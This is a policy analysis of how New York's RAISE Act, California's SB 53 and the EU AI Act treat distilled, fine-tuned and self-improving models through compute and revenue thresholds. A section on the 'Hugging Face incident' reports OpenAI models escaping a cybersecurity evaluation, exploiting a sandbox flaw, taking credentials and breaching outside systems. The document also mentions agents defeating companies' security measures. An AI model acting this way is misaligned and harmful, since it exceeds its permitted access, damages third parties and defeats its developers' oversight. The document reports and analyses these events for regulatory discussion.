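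The $5 million minimum excluded most of what remained. At the chip price used earlier, $5 million buys 7.1×10^24 FLOP, more than the 70B model's entire original training. Prices in practice are higher, so distilling into a new model of that size might have met the minimum, but distilling into an existing model would not have, because the act counted only the cost of the final training run. That run costs $3,000 in the example above, and computing would have to become about 1,700 times more expensive for it to reach $5 million.

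The act also limited its duties to a "large developer", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have created a frontier model but would have had no duties under the act. The clause therefore applied mainly to the small models that large laboratories distil from their own flagships. It would still have required those laboratories to have a safety protocol before releasing a small but capable model, even if its training was cheap.

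### New York's law after the amendments

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed to amend it. She complained in an accompanying memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

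The new text, from the New York State Senate (2026), replaces the original provisions. It removes the minimum training costs and, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms, the distillation clause. It defines a frontier model almost exactly as SB 53 does, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. Most duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

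The distillation clause may technically have been in force for about a week. The original act was to take effect 90 days after becoming law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the dates on which Hochul signed the act and its postponement. Counting 90 days from the first date gives a start of 19 March 2026, eight days before she signed the postponement.

Under the amended law, a distilled model counts only if its own training uses more than 10^26 FLOP, so the 70B student is exempt regardless of which model taught it. Frontier developers must still publish a transparency report when they release a substantially modified frontier model, and large frontier developers must also explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. From 2028, the state office that administers the law will report every year and can recommend amendments, giving New York a regular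 chance to reconsider how the law treats distilled models.

### Dollar limits, inherited status and proof

A dollar limit exempts people who could not afford to comply, which was its main purpose in both states. Its weakness is that the same money buys more computing as prices fall. At the price used here, $10 million buys 1.4×10^25 FLOP, so SB 1047's FLOP limit would have determined who acquired duties. If the price fell to a quarter, $10 million would buy 5.7×10^25 FLOP, and a developer could make a modification almost twice as large as the FLOP limit without acquiring duties. The R Street coalition objected similarly to the $100 million condition, arguing that two companies could train comparable models six months apart and only the first would face regulation. It also argued that the cost of a training run is hard to establish. Using average market prices, as SB 1047 did, makes the cost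 easier to establish but does not address falling prices.

Neither a dollar limit nor a FLOP limit suits distillation, because both measure the effort of copying rather than the much larger effort that produced the teacher's abilities. Having the student inherit the teacher's regulatory status addresses this directly and could cover even the $3,000 student. Without a minimum cost, though, it could also cover a customer-service model trained on a few thousand sample answers from a frontier model. New York's condition that the student have similar capabilities would exclude most such models, but applying it requires testing the student, and a regulator who already has the test results has less need to know which model was the teacher.

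Inherited status would work better as a trigger for testing than for every duty of a frontier developer. A law could require anyone who distils a frontier model to name the teacher model and publish results from a standard set of tests, and reserve audits and safety protocols for student models that score well. This would still miss models that improve through their own outputs or a better scaffold.

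Enforcing such a rule would require proof of distillation, and neither 2025 version of the RAISE Act required developers to record which models' outputs they had trained on. The best evidence would be the developer's own training data, bills and internal messages, which an investigator with the right legal powers could demand. The provider of a closed teacher model could search its logs for a customer who had requested millions of answers to systematically varied prompts. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, which would leave little time for such a search. If the teacher is an open-weight model on the developer's own server, no outside provider has logs to search.

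A student model's behaviour is weaker evidence. The student may repeat its teacher's unusual mistakes or name the wrong company as its maker, but a model trained on ordinary web pages may do the same, because many of those pages contain AI-written text. A provider could plant rare patterns in its outputs and look for them in a suspected student, although the student's developer might remove them by rewriting the text before training. Signs like these could justify an investigation, but a finding that a company broke the law would probably have to rest on that company's own records.

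## California's SB 53 and the total-compute line

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, dropped SB 1047's separate limit for fine-tuned models. It adds the compute of later modifications to that of the original training and compares the total with a single threshold of 10^26 operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In principle, it can cover modified models that would fall below the threshold if only the original training counted. But the text is unclear about whose compute counts, and by the end of 2026 some of the most capable models had used less training compute than the threshold.

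### What goes into the total

The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

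This wording covers some of the awkward cases from earlier sections fairly well. It counts the computing "for" a modification, which arguably includes the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, and perhaps the hundreds of trial runs that SEAL discards. An agent that writes new values directly into a model's weights isn't training it in the usual sense, but the edit could still be an "other material modification". The law doesn't define "material", so a developer could argue that a very small change doesn't count.

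The law also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Many chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer who switches to 8-bit training can reach the threshold in about half the chip time.

A new scaffold adds nothing to the total, because rewriting the software around a model does not modify the model. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's derivative category. It mentions other software in its definition of deployment and in its exclusion of harm to which the model did not materially contribute. An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its scaffold indefinitely without changing its model's status under the law.

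### Whose compute counts

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the total as cumulative compute from the initial training and any later modifications. This is clear enough when a company keeps training its own model, but much less clear when one company fine-tunes a model that another company trained. The fine-tuning company could add its own compute to the original model's full training compute (the inherited-compute reading) or count only the operations it used itself (the own-compute reading).

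The legal commentator Curl (2025) writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the statute seems to require a developer's total to include compute inherited from the model it builds on. The text supports this reading, because the count must include the original training run and nothing limits the "preceding foundation model" to one the same company made.

The best argument for the own-compute reading is the neighbouring definition of a frontier developer. It covers a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. A company that spent $30 on fine-tuning has not used 10^26 operations in any ordinary sense. The mention of a preceding model would still serve a purpose under this reading, because developers often build new versions from their own earlier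 models.

If both definitions are applied as written, a fine-tuned model could be a frontier model because of its total compute, while the company that fine-tuned it is not a frontier developer because its own share was small. This reading fits the text best, but it could leave nobody responsible for a frontier model. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 6×10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with another 6×10^25. The total of 1.2×10^26 makes the result a frontier model, but the law places its duties on developers, and neither company used enough compute to be a frontier developer.

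Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model above the threshold to answer customers' questions, the inherited-compute reading would make it a frontier developer. The own-compute reading would exclude Airbnb, but also companies whose main product is AI. Curl names Cursor, which makes a programming tool, Harvey, which makes a legal assistant, and Character.AI, which makes chatbots. These companies could fine-tune powerful open-weight models and offer abilities near the frontier with little oversight.

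Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator can easily tell whether a given Qwen model is above the threshold. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, so by the rule of thumb for training compute, it would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is almost ten times the 18 trillion that Alibaba used for the small Qwen model in the SEAL experiments. Reinforcement learning could make up part of the difference, but many Qwen models are probably well below the threshold, and Airbnb could fine-tune those without taking on duties under either reading.

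| Modification | Inherited compute counts | Only own compute counts |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb fine-tunes a Qwen model above 10^26 FLOP | Large frontier developer | No duties |
| Airbnb fine-tunes a Qwen model well below 10^26 FLOP | No duties | No duties |
| An AI start-up with revenue under $500 million fine-tunes a model above 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developer with lighter duties | No duties |
| Someone fine-tunes the 70B example once | Total of 6.30004×10^24 FLOP, no duties | Total of 4.2×10^19 FLOP, no duties |

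Whether the law counts inherited compute makes almost no difference for the 70B example. The model would need about 2.23 million fine-tuning rounds to reach 10^26 FLOP if inherited compute counts, and 2.38 million if it doesn't. At one round a day, the lower number would take 6,100 years. Even at the optimistic chip price used earlier, the extra training would cost about $66 million.

If a modification uses little compute, its exact size therefore hardly matters on either reading. If the developer inherits the original model's compute, a small fine-tune of a model above the threshold makes them a frontier developer, unless the change is too slight to be material. The same fine-tune of a model well below the threshold has no legal effect, even if it produces a much larger improvement.

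Curl proposes counting total compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. Google and Microsoft would qualify and Airbnb would not. This treats Airbnb sensibly, but it would lead to arguments about companies like Harvey, whose business is applying AI to one profession. The limit also would not help with an individual who runs a self-improvement loop at home.

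Curl also suggests that the state may need to count a teacher model's compute when a developer distils it into a smaller one. SB 53's wording doesn't clearly require this, because the student need not be a modified version of the teacher. If the law did count the teacher's compute, the 70B model would pass the threshold once somebody trained it on the outputs of a model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The state would then need to exclude students that had learned very little from their teachers.

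### What the revenue test decides

Most of SB 53's requirements depend on revenue as well as compute (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised this threshold from $100 million while the bill was under discussion, according to a California Assembly analysis.

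Only large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risk from using their own models internally. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the internal-risk summaries are confidential, and the Attorney General can enforce the law through civil penalties.

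The summaries are the part of the law that matters most for self-improvement inside a large company. Ord worried that the European rules would miss a model while its developer was improving it privately. California at least requires large developers to report risks they find at that stage to the state. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* complains that companies must file every quarter even when nothing has changed, and that the paperwork could bury the useful information. That is a fair concern about slow-moving risks, but a quarter is a long time for an automated loop, since estimates for the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors put a full run at days or weeks.

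Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor one to what its models can do. Airbnb's income from holiday rentals counts in full, while an AI laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would have only the lighter duties. The legislature seems to have accepted this limit knowingly. It acknowledges in its findings (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

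### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of the models below this threshold had advanced the frontier of AI abilities, and some had used considerably less than 10^26. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

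The figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. SB 53 counts those stages too, so figures for pre-training alone would not have ruled out the models passing the threshold during post-training.

Replying to backslashN, a commenter named Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to be above 10^26. Nesov also speculates that one of the smaller models learned partly from a larger one. If so, the smaller model's count would leave out the larger model's compute, which is the gap that Curl describes.

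Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 operations, and lowered the estimate after the announcement. So even an attentive outsider was off by a factor of three or more on some of the world's best-known models. The outside checks that Heim and Koessler value depend on someone handing over the records, and laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would have a downside for Anthropic.

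Under SB 53, a Claude model whose total training compute is below 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, so the duties attached to frontier models do not apply to it. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above the threshold, but that does not bring its other models under the law. The statute's critical safety incidents cover only frontier models, either explicitly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model below the threshold escaped its developer's control and killed people, the developer would apparently have no duty under SB 53 to report the incident.

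The Carnegie Endowment had warned in October 2025 that more efficient training could put risky models below 10^26, and this happened little more than a year later. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raised the opposite concern, that growing investment and better chips would push more developers over the threshold. Both can happen at once, because average training runs can grow while the best laboratories learn to do more with the same compute. A fixed threshold will then cover more ordinary models and still miss some of the most capable ones.

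Companies have begun to discuss measures other than compute. On the day of McCandlish's disclosure, his colleague Jared Kaplan published a record of Anthropic's pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods that a FLOP count misses. But as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would fail to cover nearly all the modifications described in the earlier sections.

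### The Hugging Face incident

The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation. According to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, OpenAI had reduced or disabled the models' usual safety restrictions for the evaluation. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated them from the internet and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the answers to the evaluation. They then obtained credentials, took over outside computers and entered part of Hugging Face's own systems. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

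The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). IT之家 reports that McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold for leaving the incident outside the rules.

Judging by the statute, compute was at most part of the problem. A critical safety incident generally requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but nothing in the legislators' account suggests harm on that scale.

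Another provision, which comes closer to applying, covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and had not asked them to escape, so the exclusion might not apply. But the state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, as well as exploited a flaw in its software. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have removed that difficulty.

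Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that replacing SB 1047 with a narrower law had been a mistake. He has a point about reporting, because SB 1047 would have covered some incidents that raised the risk of critical harm without causing it. But it had the same 10^26 threshold and would have missed equally capable models trained with less compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to toughen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed.

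### California's two reviews

Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites cases of AI agents working, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures. The Government Operations Agency reported in November after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency services office.

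*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the official summary from the Governor of California, lists the main recommendations. The state, rather than the companies, should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Independent organisations should test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting their models down. The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, to order an immediate shutdown.

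Wider incident reporting addresses the Hugging Face problem more directly than a lower compute threshold would. Baseline standards for "all" companies could also cover models below 10^26 FLOP, depending on how the legislature defines an AI company. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home may still fall outside that definition. A shutdown order would do little about copies that other people have already downloaded.

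A proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would also apply unevenly. A bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can spend on it, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The cap would not cover anyone else who ran a self-improvement loop on the 70B model. The Governor of California describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Few of the systems in the earlier sections fit this description, since people chose their tests and designed the learning procedure.

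California's Department of Technology is conducting a separate review of the definitions. It can only recommend changes to the legislature, although Curl writes that it can update the definition of a frontier model. According to the California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The final law replaced that power with an annual report. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

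Under the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology's review must consider national and international standards and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. The department should also prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training starts whether the law will cover them.

These criteria favour the own-compute reading. A company knows how much fine-tuning it plans to do, but it may be unable to find out how much compute Alibaba used to train Qwen. The criteria also favour compute over capability tests, since nobody can test a model before it is trained. Under the same provision, however, the definitions should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". McCandlish's disclosure shows that the simplest and most predictable definition no longer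 reliably covers those models. The department will have to give up some certainty if it wants the law to cover the most capable models.

### Whether to move the threshold

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said publicly that this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so a lower threshold would cover more of its models. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although a company already subject to the law would also gain if its rivals faced the same costs.

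The lower figure also appears in a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Washington and *Politico* published in October. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

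The price of computing supports part of this objection. At the optimistic rate used earlier, 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Their median forecasts imply that a threshold ten times lower would roughly double the number of models covered.

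The number of models covered is a poor guide to how many start-ups would have to comply, because one large company may train dozens of them. A revenue test can also exempt small companies without raising the compute threshold. If Congress combined a 10^25 threshold with California's $500 million revenue test, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would avoid the main duties. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a 10^25 threshold with no revenue test.

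One European study has advised raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 to match California's. That would reduce the number of models to supervise, but according to Anthropic's figures, it would also exempt some of the most capable ones.

Federal legislation could override California's threshold before any court has to interpret its cumulative clause. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that both this bill and Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

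Critics of Anthropic's draft mostly did not object to the compute threshold. Hashim objects that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards and license them. The draft would also make it hard to stop a dangerous release. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved harm on the same scale as in SB 53. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law. For a dangerous model, these criticisms matter more than the choice of threshold, since a lower threshold achieves little if the evaluators are lax and the government cannot act on what they find.

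### A tenfold change and a $30 modification

Moving the threshold by a factor of ten changes which side of it many large models fall on, but barely helps distinguish a modified model from its original. The table shows how much fine-tuning the 70B example would need to reach different thresholds, counting its original training toward the total.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Status of the original model | Fine-tuning rounds needed | Time at one round a day |
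|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Above | None | None |
| 10^25 | Below | 88,000 | 240 years |
| 10^26 | Below | 2.23 million | 6,100 years |
| 10^27 | Below | 23.7 million | 65,000 years |

A threshold of 10^24 covers the model before anyone modifies it. A single round could push another model past a threshold of 10^25 only if its total was already within 0.0005% of that threshold, and past 10^26 only if it was within 0.00005%.

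A threshold low enough to cover the fine-tuning round by itself would have to be about 4×10^19 FLOP, some 2.4 million times lower than California's. It would also cover a model with 100 million parameters trained from scratch on 70 billion tokens, which a hobbyist could make for about $30 of computing. An enormous number of models would be in scope, most of them harmless.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would still not cover the 70B example, but it would help by requiring more developers of open-weight models to consider catastrophic risks before publishing. They could test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model or puts it in a better scaffold.

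The change would also make the dispute over inherited compute much more urgent. A model the size of Qwen3.8-Max passes 10^25 FLOP after about 17.5 trillion training tokens, fewer than Alibaba used for a far smaller model. Airbnb's position would then matter in practice. If inherited compute counted, any company with enough revenue could become a large frontier developer by fine-tuning such a model for customer service. The same company could otherwise spend a few thousand dollars making the model much better at programming or hacking and have no duties under SB 53.

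## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

SB 53 leaves open whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model must count the compute used to train it. The European Union's AI Act doesn't settle this either. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on AI models, proposed that a company that modifies another company's model should take on duties for the result if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 70B example, the limit is 2.1×10^24 FLOP, or 50,000 of the small fine-tuning rounds described earlier.

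### The AI Act's two thresholds

The AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and has stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". It doesn't specify how much training compute makes a model general-purpose, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a figure. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The figure is only an indication, and a speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP would not be general-purpose if it could do nothing else.

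The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has abilities matching those of the most advanced models. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The duties fall on the model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

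The 70B example, at 6.3×10^24 FLOP, is therefore a general-purpose model but is not presumed to have systemic risk. Its original developer must complete some paperwork, but these rules don't require the developer to test whether the model is dangerous.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

In principle, the Commission's test concerns the effect of a modification. A company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is an "indicative criterion" for such a change:

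modification compute > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

To reach the one-third threshold, a developer would have to train the 70B example model on 5 trillion more tokens. That would take 137 years at one small fine-tuning round a day and cost about $1.5 million at the optimistic chip price used earlier. With LoRA, which uses a third less compute per token, the developer could train on 7.5 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold.

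Sometimes the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk
- 3.3×10^22 FLOP if it does not

These limits are a third of the least compute that a model in each group would normally have used, so the rule is usually stricter when the original model's training compute is unknown. If nobody could estimate the 70B model's training compute, the limit for modifying it would fall by a factor of 63, to about 790 fine-tuning rounds or $23,000 of computing.

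The developer of an open-weight model often publishes its size and the number of training tokens, which is enough to estimate its training compute. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. The rule is harder to apply to a model like Qwen3.8-Max, whose training compute Alibaba has not disclosed. A modifier who knows neither the token count nor the model's legal status can't tell which fallback applies, and the two fallbacks differ by a factor of 100. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines ways for providers and licensees to divide responsibility by contract, but somebody who downloads an open-weight model usually can't negotiate one.

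The Commission also counts training compute differently depending on the model's status. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only operations that contribute directly to updating the model's weights. To decide whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, it counts much more, including the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100.

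This matters for self-improvement loops, which use most of their compute on attempts they discard. In the earlier example, the 70B model wrote 10 billion tokens and trained on the best 100 million. The training used 4.2×10^19 FLOP, which counts towards the one-third limit. The generation used 1.4×10^21 FLOP, which probably doesn't, although it would count towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. SEAL's discarded trial runs probably don't count towards the one-third limit either, because they updated temporary copies rather than the model the researchers kept.

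The compute figure is only an indicator of significant change, so a modification that uses very little compute, such as a direct edit to the weights, could still pass the European Commission's underlying test. But the Commission has told companies that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company relying on this advice would have little reason to check whether a modification below that threshold had significant effects.

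The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg, academics specialising in law and operations management, argue that modifiers must be able to become providers. They give the example of someone who takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the new version, since the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning and may not know about it. Their argument is persuasive, but the one-third rule barely helps with their example, because a collection of hateful posts would have to be extraordinarily large for fine-tuning on it to require a third of a frontier model's training compute.

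### Limited duties, and a gap below 10^25

A modifier that exceeds the limit takes on only narrow duties as a provider. If the model does not pose systemic risk, the modifier must document only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need cover only the data it added. Publishing the new weights under a free and open licence also removes most of the documentation duty. None of the remaining duties requires testing the model for new capabilities.

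If the original model already has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and carry out the full set of safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large change.

The table applies the rule to a single modification of the 70B example, on the assumption that a modifier who becomes a provider must count the original model's compute towards the 10^25 threshold, because the Commission instructs providers to include the training of any existing weights.

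| Modification compute | Total compute | Modifier's position |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.1×10^24 | Up to 8.4×10^24 | Not a provider |
| 2.1×10^24 to 3.7×10^24 | 8.4×10^24 to 10^25 | Provider, with duties limited to the modification |
| Above 3.7×10^24 | Above 10^25 | Provider of a model presumed to have systemic risk |

The rule works less well when the original model is closer to 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and somebody else adds 1.5×10^24. The total is 1.05×10^25, but the modification used 17% of the original compute. The modifier is not a provider under the guidelines, and the original company never trained a model above the threshold. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

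The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published that April, proposed a separate test for this case. If the original model and the modification together used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier could reasonably be expected to know the original model's compute, the modifier would have to assess the whole model for systemic risk. The Commission explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed it. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines doesn't include this test. A court could still find that the modifier is a provider under the Act, but a company reading the guidelines would reasonably conclude that it isn't one.

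### Training by the original provider

The one-third rule doesn't apply to a company that keeps training its own model. The Commission regards everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, whether before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that the draft would have treated a provider's own later training as producing a separate model if it used enough compute.

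The European Commission says the broad definition gives companies legal certainty. Companies often make small changes to released models, and sometimes sell a more heavily post-trained version under a new name. It is hard to say which of these changes matter, so the definition treats all the versions as one model.

The versions of Qwen3.8-Max produced by Alibaba's 33 rounds of automated retraining would therefore count as one model under EU law if they all came from the same pre-training run. The retraining compute still counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing it throughout its life. For a large company running a self-improvement loop on its own model, continuous assessment is a better safeguard than a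 new set of duties each time retraining uses another third of the original compute.

Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because later versions count as the same model under the definition, the Commission accepts that a version released under a new name in 2026 may also have until then. A company could improve an old model a great deal before the deadline.

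A loop that a company runs on a private model may be covered too. The guidelines treat a model as being on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are exempt. This partly answers Ord's worry about private improvement. A model that only helps train its successor is a harder case, because it is debatable whether that work is essential to a service the company already sells.

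### Many small steps

The one-third rule applies to each modification separately, but several companies can modify a published model in turn. If four companies did this to the 70B example, each using 1.89×10^24 FLOP (30% of the original training compute) at a cost of about $1.3 million, they would together add 120% of the original compute, but no single company would reach one third.

| Step | Total after the step | Limit if the first model is the original | Limit if the model received is the original |
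|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.19×10^24 | 2.1×10^24 | 2.1×10^24 |
| 2 | 1.01×10^25 | 2.1×10^24 | 2.73×10^24 |
| 3 | 1.20×10^25 | 2.1×10^24 | 3.36×10^24 |
| 4 | 1.39×10^25 | 2.1×10^24 | 3.99×10^24 |

The total passes 10^25 FLOP at the second step, but only by about 1%, which is well within the error the Commission allows. By the fourth step it is clearly over the threshold, and still no provider has safety duties for the model.

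The guidelines don't define which model is the "original" in such a chain. It could be the model from the first pre-training run. The Commission's wording supports this reading, since it contrasts modifiers with the "original provider", and the first three companies in the chain never became providers. Under this reading, the limit would stay at 2.1×10^24 FLOP for everyone.

The original model could also be the one that each company received. The Commission defines a model's training compute as the total that contributed to updating its weights, which would naturally include earlier modifications. On this reading, the limit grows with every modification. Four companies in a row, each using just under a third of the compute of the model it received, could raise the total to 3.2 times that of the first model, or about 2×10^25 FLOP for the 70B model. If the first model always counts as the original,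 they could reach at most 2.3 times, or 1.5×10^25 FLOP.

Neither reading stops the chain, because both compare one company's contribution with something larger. A rule that added up all modifications since the last version with an accountable provider would apply to the second company, whose step brings the added compute to 60%. That company would then be responsible for work it didn't do, and it would need reliable records of what the first company did.

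A single company could try the same thing by splitting a large modification into several smaller ones. The guidelines don't address this case either, but it seems easier to settle. The Commission already treats an original provider's successive rounds of training as one continuous process, and it would make little sense to treat a modifier's rounds as separate.

For cheap self-improvement loops, the problem of many small steps adding up to more than the limit is mostly theoretical, since even a century of daily fine-tuning rounds would total less than that. The problem matters for companies that spend a million dollars or more on each modification.

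### Relative and absolute thresholds

The Commission's draft set thresholds for modifications that did not depend on how much compute the original model had used. Anyone who used more than about 3×10^21 FLOP to modify a general-purpose model would have become a provider with the ordinary duties. For models that already had systemic risk, the safety duties would have started at about 3×10^24 FLOP. These figures were a third of the draft's thresholds for the models themselves, which were 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models and 10^25 for those with systemic risk.

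The table compares both with the final rule. The percentages are shares of the original model's training compute.

| Original model | Final rule: one third | Fixed limit of 3×10^21 | Fixed limit of 3×10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose model, 10^23 FLOP | 3.3×10^22 | 3% | 3,000% |
| 70B example, 6.3×10^24 FLOP | 2.1×10^24 | 0.05% | 48% |
| Frontier model, 10^26 FLOP | 3.3×10^25 | 0.003% | 3% |

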